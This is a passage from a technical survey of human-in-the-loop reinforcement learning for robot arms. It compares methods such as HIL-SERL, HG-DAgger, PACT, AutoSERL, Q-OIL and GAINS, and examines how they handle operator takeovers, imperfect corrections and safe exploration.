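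The program handed control back as the learner improved. In the ring task, the learner's share of control rose from 36% to 91% while its success rate rose from 0 to 88%. To find out how much the learned timing contributed, Lin and colleagues replaced it with fixed probabilities of 30% for the learner, 50% for trajectory correction and 20% for CodePolicy. Success fell from 88% to 75% in the ring task and from 85% to 80% in the towel task. Removing trajectory correction lowered success to 50% and 47%, and removing CodePolicy lowered it to 0 in both tasks.

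Good timing therefore helped, but having a capable helper mattered more. In one failure, AutoSERL's gripper closed without catching the ring, and the system intervened by returning the arm to the demonstrated path, then continued with the gripper empty. Only a helper able to reopen the gripper and try again could have saved the attempt. Somebody has to build that ability into CodePolicy for each kind of task, and the rate of human control does not include this work.

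It also leaves out the time people spend watching. The ring task took 131 minutes of training, and a person controlled the arm for 0.3% of the steps, or roughly 24 seconds. A person could take over at any time as a safety measure, so an operator may have had to stay nearby for the other 130 minutes. Most takeovers came early in training, when the learner was most likely to do something unsafe. That suggests an operator could eventually leave, but Lin and colleagues did not test how soon.

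## How do human takeovers train robots today?

HIL-SERL, the system that Lin and colleagues partly automated, depends on an operator who watches the robot practise and takes over when it goes wrong. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Luo, Xu and colleagues used it to teach robot arms to assemble parts of a computer, a car dashboard and an IKEA shelf. Several teams that published new takeover methods in 2026 built on HIL-SERL or used it as their main comparison.

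### Why practice is harder on a real arm

Rosenstein and Barto's simulated arm made 5,000 practice attempts. If each attempt took ten seconds, a real arm would need almost 14 hours, not counting the time to put the parts back in place. Failures in a simulator also do no physical damage, but uncontrolled movements of a real robot can damage it or its surroundings, as Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*.

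Rewards are rare, too. When a robot has to push a plug into a socket, only a tiny fraction of possible positions count as success, so a learner that moves at random may never find one. A designer could add rewards for partial progress, but Luo and colleagues consider this slow work that must be repeated for each task and is infeasible for some complex ones. HIL-SERL therefore gives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. (Tasks that involve grasping also have a small penalty for using the gripper.) Luo and colleagues tested the same learner without demonstrations or takeovers on three tasks, and its success rate was 0% on all of them.

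### What HIL-SERL does with a takeover

Training goes through five steps:

1. An operator steers the robot with a SpaceMouse, a 3D mouse, to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. This takes about five minutes.
2. A neural network learns to recognize success in the camera images. It is usually more than 95% accurate, and its verdict becomes the reward.
3. The operator demonstrates the task 20 to 30 times. These recordings go into a demonstration buffer.
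4. The robot starts practising, choosing ten actions per second, and its experience goes into a separate replay buffer. Meanwhile, another program trains the action values and the policy, drawing half of each batch from each buffer, and regularly sends the robot an updated policy.
5. The operator watches and takes over when the robot is stuck or heading for a state it can't recover from. The steps under human control go into both buffers, while the robot's own steps go only into the replay buffer.

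Storing takeover steps in both the demonstration buffer and the replay buffer makes the learner train on them more often. Half of each batch comes from each buffer, so if the demonstration buffer holds 2,000 steps and the replay buffer 10,000, the learner samples a given step from the demonstration buffer five times as often as one from the replay buffer. A takeover step is in both, so the learner samples it six times as often as one of the robot's own steps.

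The learner updates the value of the operator's action as it would for any other action. As in the fork example, a correct move therefore gets little credit until the learner can continue from the resulting state. Suppose the operator moves a memory card to just above its slot, but the robot's current policy would usually fail from there, so the new state has a value of only 0.1. With the discount factor of 0.97 that Luo and colleagues used for this task, the target value for the operator's action is about 0.10, even if the operator goes on to insert the card.

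In Luo and colleagues' experience, the policy improves faster when the operator makes specific corrections and otherwise lets the robot explore. They warn against persistently using long takeovers that end in success, especially early in training, because these inflate the value estimates and can make learning unstable. Their own operators began with long, infrequent takeovers and switched to shorter ones as the robot improved, so the problem seems to be using long takeovers habitually.

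The arm's controller, as well as the operator, helps prevent damage. It pulls the arm towards a target position like a spring, and Luo and colleagues limit how far away that target can be, which limits the force of a collision. They used the trained policies to assemble a motherboard, and the computer started up afterwards.

### Copying corrections without a reward

Before HIL-SERL, robots could learn from corrections, but mainly by imitation. The simplest form of imitation is behavioural cloning, in which a program learns from recorded demonstrations to predict an expert's action. But one mistake can take the program into states that the expert never visited, where it makes more mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how errors can grow with the square of a task's length. If a program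 errs in 0.1% of the states that the expert visits, it can make an average of 100² × 0.001 = 10 mistakes in a 100-step task, instead of the 0.1 expected if errors grew in proportion to the task's length.

Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), lets the learner act. For each state the learner reaches, the expert judges whether the action was right and, if not, what the learner should have done, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025). The program adds the answers to all the earlier data, retrains the policy and repeats the process.

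Steering while the learner drives is awkward for a human expert because the car doesn't respond to the wheel. If control switches back and forth at random, the steering seems to lag. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the person take over completely and keep control until they choose to hand it back. It records only the person's actions during these stretches and trains the policy to copy them.

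Kelly and colleagues tested HG-DAgger on a car that had to weave between parked cars on a two-lane road, in simulation and with a real car among simulated obstacles. The driver took over by turning the wheel and handed control back by pressing a button. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning, as measured by collisions and how often the car left the road. They caution that the method is unsuitable where a person can't recognize danger and react quickly enough.

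HIL-SERL's operator does much the same job as this driver, but HG-DAgger has no reward that could show whether another action would have been better than the person's. Even DAgger's theoretical guarantee only limits how much worse than the expert the learner can perform, and that limit depends on how well the learner can imitate. A learner might still beat an inconsistent expert by smoothing out errors, but nothing in the training rewards it for doing so.

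HIL-SERL discounts later rewards, which favors faster policies. Inserting a memory card takes 8.3 seconds on average with HG-DAgger and 4.8 seconds with HIL-SERL. At ten steps per second and a discount factor of γ = 0.97, success after 8.3 seconds is worth about 0.08 at the start of an attempt, while success after 4.8 seconds is worth about 0.23.

### The results on real tasks

Luo and colleagues gave HG-DAgger the same number of training attempts as HIL-SERL and aimed for a similar number of takeovers per attempt. They then tested both on 100 attempts per task. HIL-SERL succeeded on every attempt at every task in the table.

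| Task | HIL-SERL training | Success with imitation | Time per attempt, imitation | Time per attempt, HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 8.3 s | 4.8 s |
| Mounting a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% | 6.7 s | 3.3 s |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 h | 26% | 13.4 s | 6.7 s |
| Clipping a USB cable into place | 1.25 h | 95% | 7.2 s | 4.2 s |
| Fitting the top panel of an IKEA shelf | 1 h | 35% | 8.9 s | 2.4 s |
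| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 h | 41% | 20.3 s | 8.8 s |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% | 16.1 s | 13.6 s |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 h | 2% | 9.1 s | 7.2 s |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 3.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% | Not reported | Not reported |

Across these tasks and two other shelf panels, imitation averaged a 49.7% success rate. That average includes the pan and Jenga tower tasks, where the imitation policy was trained by ordinary behavioural cloning because takeovers would have been impractical. For the ten tasks that used HG-DAgger, the average is 54.2%.

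Luo and colleagues tested the contribution of takeovers more directly by giving the reinforcement learner 200 demonstrations but no takeovers. It succeeded in 48% of attempts with the memory card, none with the dashboard and all of them with the pan. With only about 20 demonstrations plus takeovers, it succeeded every time on the first two tasks. Takeovers therefore helped more than many extra demonstrations in the two assembly tasks, but the robot did not need them to flip the object with the pan.

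The share of time under human control fell during training and eventually reached zero. An operator who waits longer before stepping in also lowers this share, but the final tests confirm that the robot no longer needed help. With HG-DAgger, the share did not fall consistently, but imitation does not always have this problem. In Kelly and colleagues' driving experiment, the last round of training produced fewer corrections because the car could avoid unsafe situations by itself.

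These results are impressive for such short training, but each policy learned only one task in a narrow setting. For example, the memory card's starting position varied by only a few centimetres, and Luo and colleagues did not test the method in unstructured environments. Other teams, including Lin and colleagues, have since obtained lower success rates with HIL-SERL on their own robots and tasks.

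### Imitating the operator only when the operator is better

In the memory-card example, the operator's correct move got a target of only 0.10 because the robot could not yet finish the job. Wang and Wang (2026) argue in *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* that this kind of update makes HIL-SERL slow to benefit from takeovers. Their method sets the target from what happened in the rest of the attempt. If the operator inserts the card 20 steps later, the move's target is 0.97²⁰, or about 0.54, regardless of what the robot would have done. The method also scores short sequences of actions, called chunks, instead of single actions.

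To update the policy, the program compares the recorded action in each stored state, which may be the operator's, with the action the current policy would take. It then trains the policy to imitate whichever has the higher estimated value. If the operator's action is worth 0.8 and the policy's is worth 0.6, the policy moves towards the operator's action. Once the policy's own action is worth 0.85, it replaces the operator's as the target. If the program instead searched all possible actions for the highest value, it might choose an untried action whose estimated value was far too high.

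Wang and Wang tested this on a real robot arm that had to pick up a USB plug and insert it into a computer, starting from 20 demonstrations. The best version reached 99% success in 30 minutes. A version without chunks took an hour to reach 96%, and HIL-SERL took about five hours to reach 100%. In two simulated assembly tasks, the best version reached 99% in 0.32 and 0.38 hours, while HIL-SERL took 3.19 and 3.85 hours to reach 100%.

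The speed-up is probably real, but these figures may exaggerate it. They show when each method reached its best result, and HIL-SERL may have passed 96% well before its peak. In simulation, the new method's time also excluded any training before the program saved its first policy, while HIL-SERL's time covered all of its recorded training. Wang and Wang list experiments that would separate the effects of the new value estimates and selective imitation, but have not yet reported them.

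### Who gets the credit for a rescued attempt?

Using the actual outcome can credit the robot for its mistakes. Suppose a robot drifts away from the socket, the operator brings it back, and the plug goes in. The success then raises the values of the robot's bad moves as well as the operator's good ones. HIL-SERL can make the same error more gradually, as the reward passes back from step to step.

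*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PACT, a method meant to remove the undeserved credit. PACT first trains a model on 20 demonstrations to estimate how far along a task is, assuming that progress rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. After a successful attempt that included a takeover, PACT looks for a point before the takeover at which estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. It marks a bad stretch from that point until estimated progress recovers or the operator takes over.

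The takeover also shows that the operator preferred a different action from the one the policy would have chosen. If the program values the policy's action at 0.7 and the operator's at 0.5, its ranking is wrong by 0.2. It subtracts up to this amount from the target values in the bad stretch: the full 0.2 at the end, about 0.045 halfway through and 0.01 at the start, where the evidence that the robot was going wrong is weakest. PACT also moves the policy directly towards the operator's first action in each takeover and away from the action it replaced, on the assumption that the operator knew better.

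The comparison with HIL-SERL used five tasks on a real robot arm: pressing down a toaster handle, putting a block into a matching hole, picking up a toy banana, moving an eggplant to a plate, and transferring a part from one peg to another.

| Task | Success, HIL-SERL → PACT | Steps under human control, HIL-SERL → PACT | Training time, HIL-SERL → PACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster handle | 85% → 95% | 43.6% → 19.1% | 23.2 → 21.4 min |
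| Block | 73% → 90% | 45.3% → 32.5% | 51.8 → 30.3 min |
| Banana | 67% → 95% | 35.8% → 26.1% | 75.0 → 46.6 min |
| Eggplant | 55% → 70% | 54.9% → 36.6% | 110.8 → 94.5 min |
| Peg transfer | 10% → 62.5% | 56.0% → 47.2% | 142.6 → 122.1 min |
| Average | 58.0% → 82.5% | 47.1% → 32.3% | 80.7 → 63.0 min |

PACT did better on every measure in every task. In the block task, the success rate after 30 minutes was 90% with the full method, 80% without the direct push towards the operator's action, and 60% without the correction to the values. The correction therefore seems to matter more than the push, although this comparison covers only one task.

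Liu and colleagues also compared the estimated values in the bad stretches with the returns that followed. On average, HIL-SERL's estimates were 0.02 to 0.11 above the returns, while PACT's were 0.04 to 0.15 below them. PACT's estimates were further from the returns in four of the five tasks. But those returns came from attempts that the operator had rescued, so an accurate value for the robot's own behaviour should be lower than the return. PACT's weak point is more likely to be its progress model. If a task requires backing up or repeating a movement, the model may score a necessary step as a bad one.

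### Adding small corrections to a finished policy

HIL-SERL learns each task from scratch. Many robots already have an imitation policy that works some of the time, and a different team, Liu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-ResRL*, uses reinforcement learning to correct such a policy without changing it. At each step, the robot carries out

a = a_base + λ·a_res

where a_base is the action of the frozen imitation policy and a_res is a correction from a small trainable network. The number λ, from 0 to 1, limits the size of the correction. If the imitation policy moves the gripper 10 mm forwards and the scaled correction is 2 mm to the left, the gripper does both.

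When the operator steps in, their input replaces a_res, so they adjust the imitation policy's movement, whereas HIL-SERL's operator would replace it. The program stores corrections in both buffers, as HIL-SERL does. The operator also judges success, because the camera images don't always show whether a plug is all the way in.

The three tasks were moving an aviation plug to a target, standing it upright, and inserting it into a socket with several holes. Liu and colleagues started with two kinds of imitation policy, Diffusion Policy and π₀.₅ (a model that turns camera images and language instructions into movements). Both had learned from 50 to 80 demonstrations per task and succeeded 50% to 80% of the time. After 40 to 90 minutes of training with takeovers, their success rates exceeded 90%. HIL-SERL did less well at standing the plug upright and inserting it within the 1.5 hours allowed,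 but it started without an imitation policy.

The operator also made training safer. In one hour of practice on the socket task, the robot made 15 automatic emergency stops without human help and 2 with it. Even with the operator's help, the robot needed a sensor that measured contact forces to learn the task, because the gripper hid the socket from the cameras. It reached 93% success with the sensor but only 50% without it.

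The approach needs a reasonably good policy to start from, because a method designed for small corrections can't do much for a robot that is going the wrong way. Luo and colleagues tested an earlier residual method, without takeovers, on imitation policies that succeeded 12% of the time with the memory card, 35% with the dashboard and 46% with the pan. Success fell to 0% on the two assembly tasks, the memory card and the dashboard, and rose to 97% with the pan. Takeovers might have improved these results.

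### Training without an operator

Even when a robot makes better use of corrections, someone still has to watch it. Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that this constant vigilance limits how long and how widely robots can train, because operators get tired, react inconsistently and must be paid by the hour. This may not matter much for one task, since HIL-SERL took about two hours on average in Luo and colleagues' experiments. But each new task needs its own training, so a hundred tasks would take about 200 hours of supervision.

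AutoSERL gets its corrections from a single demonstration. It compares the robot's position with a section of the recorded path, and this section moves forward during the attempt. If the robot is more than 2 cm from the nearest point in the section, and that point lies ahead of the robot, the program steers the robot there. If the robot gets stuck near the object, the program moves it back to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten of these interventions, the program permanently stops intervening.

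Liu and colleagues measured how long AutoSERL and HIL-SERL took to succeed in 50 out of 50 test attempts. HIL-SERL started with 20 demonstrations and had a human operator.

| Task | AutoSERL | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a USB plug | 8 min | 6 min |
| Inserting a power plug | 8 min | 8 min |
| Hanging up a clothes hanger | 33 min | 48 min |
| Hanging up a correction tape | 25 min | 60 min |
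| Hanging up a spoon | 35 min | 70 min |
| Opening a drawer | 45 min | 45 min |

The tasks were easier than most of those in the earlier experiments. HIL-SERL learned to insert a USB plug in 6 minutes here, compared with 2.5 hours for Luo and colleagues and about 5 hours for Wang and Wang. It learned faster because the robot already held the plug and nothing in the scene varied between attempts. AutoSERL also did well when the power plug's starting position varied by up to 3 cm, although the program then kept intervening throughout training.

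The learner can still improve on the demonstration. In the power-plug task, a deliberately inefficient demonstration took 99 steps, and the trained policy took 54. Without the rule for stopping the interventions, performance on the drawer task peaked and then declined, partly because the robot came to rely on the corrections.

AutoSERL automates corrections, but a person still has to choose the recovery points and label each attempt as a success or failure. One recorded path also can't show the robot how to recover from every kind of failure. When Lin and colleagues tested AutoSERL on their own tasks, the automatic corrections sometimes produced no further successes, and a person had to step in. The operator controlled 0.1% of the training steps when the robot was inserting a tube and 33.55% when it was folding a towel.

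## What happens when the teacher is wrong or inconsistent?

When an operator takes the controls from a struggling robot, their movements are often no better than what the robot would have done. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise simulated robots that were learning three manipulation tasks with HIL-SERL. All eight were familiar with steering robots remotely. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. Choosing between the two at random would give 50%.

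A wrong action is one of four faults that a learner may have to cope with:

- The teacher names or carries out a wrong action, such as sending the cliff walker back when the way ahead is clear.
- The teacher gives a rule that is right in some states only. "Keep going forward" works along a straight edge but not where the path turns.
- Corrections conflict, because two teachers prefer different routes or one teacher changes routes from day to day.
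- The teacher takes over at a poor moment, perhaps long after the walker went wrong.

### How good are people's corrections?

Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a separate reference learner on each task and judged the corrections by its action values. The only reward was for finishing, so an action that leaves n steps to go is worth about γⁿ, and comparing two values means comparing two estimated times to the goal. With γ = 0.99, a value of 0.82 corresponds to about 20 steps and a value of 0.53 to about 63.

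They then divided the estimated time after each action by the time after the reference learner's own choice, so a perfect action scores 1. People's prerecorded demonstrations averaged 1.91, and their corrections averaged 3.16. Measured from start to finish, 83% of takeovers made slower progress than the reference learner would have, including 30.1% that left the robot further from the goal.

The score of 3.16 is probably too harsh. A robot that makes one poor movement and then acts well should usually lose only a few steps, unless it drops something. The reference values are also estimates, and may be unreliable for movements the reference learner rarely made. Some of those movements may have been part of a different but workable plan, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. The comparison with demonstrations is more informative, since both were scored using the same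 values.

Teachers who follow different plans can mislead a learner even when every correction is sensible. If one operator steers the gripper 5 cm to the left of an object and another steers it 5 cm to the right, a learner that imitates the average steers the gripper into the object.

### A harmless-looking rule

In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her baby. In *Human-Allied Relational Reinforcement Learning*, Golivand, Shindo and colleagues (2025) gave a learner the rule "whenever you are on a ladder, go up". In a version without enemies, the learner could find a near-optimal policy by itself. With the rule, it began climbing down the ladder so it could climb up again.

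The fault lay in how the program used the rule. It kept the advised action's value a small margin above every other action's. Suppose the margin is 0.05, γ is 0.99 and reaching the baby earns a reward of 1. On the upper half of the ladder, "up" must be worth at least 0.05 more than "down". But "down" leads to the lower half, from which the learner can climb back, so raising the value of "up" also raises the value of "down". The values stop rising only when "up" is worth about 2.5. On the platform above, stepping back onto the ladder then has a higher value than walking to the baby.

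The published scores show less damage than this description suggests. GPT-5 wrote a set of sensible rules, and each score is the share of them that the trained policy followed. Without enemies, the learner followed all three of GPT-5's rules with no advice, with the ladder rule alone and with extra rewards alone. It followed two of the three with the ladder rule and extra rewards together.

Advice on request worked better. After each round of training, the learner asked an expert about the state where its policy was most uncertain, meaning its action probabilities were closest to equal. It could ask three questions in Kangaroo, now with a monkey as an enemy, and five in Seaquest, a submarine game.

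| Share of the sensible rules followed | Kangaroo with a monkey | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 25% | 21% |
| Expert names an action | 75% | 44% |
| Expert names an action and the condition that calls for it | 100% | 75% |

A stated condition, such as "because oxygen is low", lets the learner reuse the advice like a general rule. However, the learner that asked questions also received more advice, and more specific advice, than the learner given the ladder rule. Golivand and colleagues did not test a learner that asked the same number of questions at random moments, so the benefit of asking when uncertain remains unclear.

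The paper calls the advice a soft constraint because the learner follows it only with a certain probability. But the program restores the margin whenever the learner takes the advised action, whatever the outcome. Wrong advice would therefore be hard to unlearn, and the paper did not test any.

### When do people step in?

The same person can take over at different times when shown the same failure twice. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (*GAINS*, 2026) showed two operators 100 videos of a robot policy failing at 52 tasks. Each operator watched every video five times and marked when they would have intervened. For both, more than half of the interventions differed in timing by more than a third of a second. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. The figures may be different for live training, because the operators were watching videos rather than supervising a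 robot, and had already seen the ending after the first viewing.

These delays matter most for a method such as RLIF, which penalizes the learner on the step just before a takeover. If the robot chooses ten actions per second, γ is 0.97 and the penalty is −1, a penalty that comes 3 steps (0.3 seconds) after the mistake is worth about −0.91 when discounted back to it. After 33 steps (3.3 seconds), it is worth only about −0.37, and the actions in between, which may have been attempts to recover, are penalized more than the mistake.

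Teegavarapu and colleagues found that the robot's actions at the moment of takeover were about as good as its actions at other times. People tended to step in when the robot had stopped making progress, and a penalty on the last action does not capture this. The researchers built a simulated supervisor that usually takes over when the estimated value has fallen by more than 0.158 in nine steps. On new data, it identified 61% of the steps under human control, but only 17.5% of the steps it picked were correct, compared with 8% for steps picked at random.

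### A bonus that cannot spread

Q-OIL treats a correction as something worth trying. It adds a small bonus, 0.025 in the main simulations, to the value of each action a person carries out. The policy also weakly imitates the corrections.

With ordinary Q-learning, this bonus would cause the same trouble as the ladder rule. In a takeover of 20 steps, the bonuses would add about 0.45 to the value of the state where it began, nearly half the reward for finishing the task. The learner would come to value the mistakes that made a person step in. Q-OIL avoids this by keeping two sets of values. One learns from the task's reward alone, and the other uses the target

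r + bonus + γ Q_task(s′,a′)

where Q_task comes from the first set. The policy follows the second set, in which each action can receive the bonus only once. If the robot's action is worth 0.51 and the human's is worth 0.50, the bonus raises the human's to 0.525 and the learner leans towards it. If the robot's action is worth 0.60, the learner can overrule the person.

The two sets of values had to be separate, because with a single set the success rate fell as the bonus grew. With separate sets, it stayed stable for bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5. When four people trained robots on two simulated tasks, Q-OIL outperformed all the other methods tested, including HIL-SERL, which failed to learn within 8,000 to 12,000 steps.

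On a real robot with two arms, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while a version without the bonus never did. Q-OIL also poured coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the version without the bonus. These tests were small, but they favored Q-OIL, as the simulations did.

### Preparing for the worse outcomes

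GAINS addresses inconsistent timing by estimating a range of possible returns for each action instead of a single average. The robot receives a reward of +10 for success and −1 for the step before a takeover. To choose an action, the program draws several candidates from the policy and picks the one with the highest average return over the lower part of its range (the bottom 50% or 70%, depending on the task).

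Suppose a shortcut returns 9 in three cases out of five, and −1 in the other two because the operator steps in. A slower route always returns 4. The shortcut has the higher average, 5 against 4, but its worst three cases average (−1 − 1 + 9)/3, or about 2.3. The robot compares the routes by their worst three cases, so it takes the slower one.

Zhang and colleagues tested GAINS on four simulated tasks. People decided when to intervene, but trained programs supplied the corrective actions, so people could be wrong only about timing. On the hardest pushing task, arranging three boxes, GAINS reached 94% success, well ahead of the other methods. Ignoring the lower part of the range when picking actions reduced success by 13.4% and added 28 safety violations on average. On two real tasks, picking up a spoon and inserting a USB plug, GAINS passed 90% success within 35 to 60 minutes.

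These results are good evidence that the method works, but weaker evidence that it works by coping with inconsistent teachers. No experiment compared consistent with inconsistent timing, and the range of returns also widens because the box sometimes slides out of the workspace. The largest drop in the box task, 30.7%, came from removing an adjustment that has little to do with the teacher and instead helps the learner use a large, rare reward.

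A learner trained with GAINS never has to copy a correction, so it can reject the teacher's actions. It is less able to discount the timing of the teacher's interventions, because GAINS gives extra weight to worse outcomes, which include the times a nervous operator interrupted something that was going well. In the shortcut example, the learner gives up the faster route whether or not the two takeovers were necessary.

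### Following the teacher more closely in some states

Mo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *OHP-RL*, push the policy towards the human's action and away from the action it replaced, as PACT does. Their program also learns how strong this push should be in each state. Where a person has intervened, the strength aims for

1 / (1 + e^−(Q(s, human) − Q(s, robot)))

where "robot" means the action that the current policy would take. If the human's action is worth 0.8 and the robot's 0.3, the strength is 0.62. If the values are the other way round, it is 0.38. In states where nobody has intervened, the program trains the strength towards 0.

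The learner can only partly overrule a correction. Success earns a reward of 1, so the values lie roughly between 0 and 1, and the formula gives corrections a strength between about 0.27 and 0.73. Even when the human's action is clearly worse, the correction still pushes the learner toward it, and the ordinary reinforcement update has to outweigh that push.

Mo and colleagues compared their method with others on a real robot arm. SILRI, one of the other methods, also uses reinforcement learning but trains an additional policy to imitate the corrections.

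| Success without help | HIL-SERL | HG-DAgger | SILRI | OHP-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a bell | 98% | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Pushing a ball | 36% | 26% | 46% | 70% |
| Moving a sandbag | 16% | 12% | 66% | 68% |

Cruder corrections hurt OHP-RL less than SILRI in the sandbag task. When the operator only steered the arm away from danger, instead of moving it close to the desired path, success fell from 68% to 52% with OHP-RL and from 66% to 30% with SILRI. A crude correction still correctly shows what not to do, and OHP-RL uses that information, while a method that imitates the operator copies a movement that does not advance the task.

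At least in the bell task, the easiest of the three, limiting the teacher's influence to the right states apparently mattered more than checking the teacher's advice there by comparing the two actions' values. When Mo and colleagues replaced the comparison with a constant target of 0.5 wherever a person had intervened, the robot still succeeded every time, though it took 3.0 seconds instead of 2.4. When they used a strength of 0.5 everywhere, success fell to 76%.

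### Sorting good corrections from bad ones

Operators have particular trouble taking over a humanoid robot. *ROVE* (2026) describes a system in which the operator wears a virtual-reality headset and motion-capture equipment and must match the robot's pose before taking control. Even skilled operators then hesitate, pull the hands back or spend time adapting before they make progress.

*ROVE* divides each rescued attempt into the robot's own actions, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. It applies a penalty of 1 at every step and a penalty of 500 at the end of the adaptation. This groups the operator's fumbling during adaptation with the failure that led to it, and the recovery keeps its higher value.

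The program also estimates the value of each situation optimistically, giving results above its estimate a weight of 0.7 and results below it a weight of 0.3. If half the recordings from a position go on to earn −40 and the other half −100, the estimate is 0.7 × (−40) + 0.3 × (−100) = −58, whereas an ordinary average would be −70. The program then labels the 30% of action sequences that compare best with these estimates as good and the rest as bad. The policy learns from both kinds, and the program steers it towards the good ones. A human's action can get either label, so the program can overrule the operator.

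The results support treating corrections as mixed in quality. HG-DAgger, which imitated every correction, did worse on both test tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated as the operators had. *ROVE* raised success over three rounds of practice and correction from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% at putting bread in a toaster.

The evidence for where to place the penalty is weaker. Moving it to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65% to 50% in a version that looked further ahead, but with 20 test attempts, that is a difference of three successes. Placing the penalty too late can also do harm by discarding the first useful movements of a recovery.

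### Letting advisers say how sure they are

All these programs have to determine on their own which corrections are reliable. *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) attaches an uncertainty u to each piece of advice, from 0 (certain) to 1 (no information). Policy Shaping instead uses one number, the consistency C, for the whole teacher, and a wrong value can badly mislead the learner. If the program assumes C = 0.8 for a teacher who is right 60% of the time, it treats two approvals as odds of 16 to 1 instead of 2.25 to 1.

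In Dagenais and David's test, a learner crosses a frozen lake of 12 by 12 squares, a fifth of which are holes. Before the learner starts, an adviser rates some of the squares from −2 to +2, and each rating has an uncertainty, u. The program splits the remaining certainty, 1 − u, into belief and disbelief that the square is good. It then combines these with the learner's initial policy, which gives each of the four moves a probability of 25%. If the adviser reports a hole with u = 0.8, the probability of stepping into it falls to 22%. It falls to 16% with u = 0.5 and to 0 with u = 0.

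The learner then trains on the task's reward alone, so experience can correct advice that came with some uncertainty. But if an adviser reports a hole with complete certainty, the learner never steps on that square and can't discover a mistake. If the report is wrong and the square lies on the only route to the goal, the learner will not reach the goal. The formula also fails when two completely certain advisers contradict each other, because it then divides by zero. Dagenais and David tested pairs of advisers, but the advisers in each pair had complementary knowledge of the lake.

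Stating uncertainty helps only if advisers know when they might be wrong. The researchers did not test this, because their main adviser was a program that gave correct advice and they set its uncertainty themselves.

### What it costs to doubt a good teacher

Since the advice was right, these tests show what a learner loses by discounting it. Dagenais and David (2025), in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, ran a similar experiment on another lake of the same size. Their adviser was one of the researchers and knew the whole map. The table shows the average number of successful crossings in 10,000 attempts.

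| Stated uncertainty | Program rates all squares, 2024 | Person rates 10%, 2024 | Program rates all squares, 2025 | Person rates 10%, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,386 | 8,908 | 9,900 | 9,768 |
| 0.2 | 8,511 | 8,608 | 9,686 | 8,538 |
| 0.4 | 7,477 | 4,727 | 7,974 | 6,121 |
| 0.6 | 2,752 | 2,738 | 5,094 | 3,489 |
| 0.8 | 1,454 | 1,908 | 1,503 | 1,126 |
| No advice | 607 | 607 | 698 | 698 |

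A little doubt cost little, but at an uncertainty of 0.8 the learner lost most of the benefit. In 2025, when the program rated only the holes and the goal at that level, the learner managed 524 crossings, fewer than without advice. Dagenais and David report a statistically significant benefit at uncertainties up to 0.4 but none at 0.6 or above. (The second finding is hard to reconcile with averages of 5,094 and 698 over 30 runs each.)

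Caution hurt the robot methods less, partly because they could keep comparing the teacher's actions with results. Teegavarapu and colleagues replaced the human with simulated teachers at four skill levels. With a teacher that always succeeded, most methods learned quickly, and simple imitation was competitive. Q-OIL's lead was largest with the weakest teachers, which succeeded in 42% to 58% of attempts. In the sandbag task, OHP-RL did about as well as SILRI when the corrections were precise.

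The main drawback of GAINS was slower learning. On the two easier simulated tasks, where the corrective actions were reliable, AWAC, which imitates the better recorded actions, learned faster and reached a similar success rate. Too much caution also slowed GAINS. When it considered only the worst 10% of outcomes in a cube-lifting task, its success rate after 4,000 training steps was 10% lower than when it considered the worst 70%.

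## How much dangerous exploration can a teacher prevent?

In their 2015 survey, García and Fernández name two ways a teacher can make exploration safer. The teacher can steer the learner towards the useful parts of a task, so that it needs fewer attempts and has fewer chances to go wrong. The teacher can also supply a safe action when the learner is about to enter a catastrophic state, meaning one that does serious damage or that the learner can't recover from.

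The expected number of accidents is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of an accident in each, and the two methods reduce different factors. The cliff walker with ε = 0.1 fell on about 22% of its crossings, so 100 practice crossings would mean about 22 falls. A teacher whose advice halves the practice needed reduces this to about 11, though each crossing is as risky as before. Most of the drop in failures in Sophie's Kitchen came from needing fewer attempts. A teacher who stops nine falls in ten instead reduces the chance of an accident in each attempt. The chance of falling drops from 0.025 to 0.0025 per step, so the risk over a ten-step crossing is 1 − 0.9975¹⁰, or about 2.5%. Lowering ε to 0.01 had the same effect, but it also reduced the walker's harmless random moves, which a teacher who blocks only the step over the edge leaves alone.

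At a 2.5% risk per crossing, the chance of at least one fall in 100 crossings is about 92%. To keep that chance below 1%, the teacher could miss only about one dangerous step in 2,500. Going from 22 falls to two or three is a large improvement if the walker can start again each time, but a team with only one robot would probably lose it either way.

### Feedback comes after the first fall

Disapproval comes too late to prevent the cliff walker's first fall, unless the teacher has already criticized a milder mistake, such as stepping onto an edge square. *The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019) points out that Policy Shaping has the same problem when it relies on feedback, because the learner needs time to collect enough of it to know which actions to avoid.

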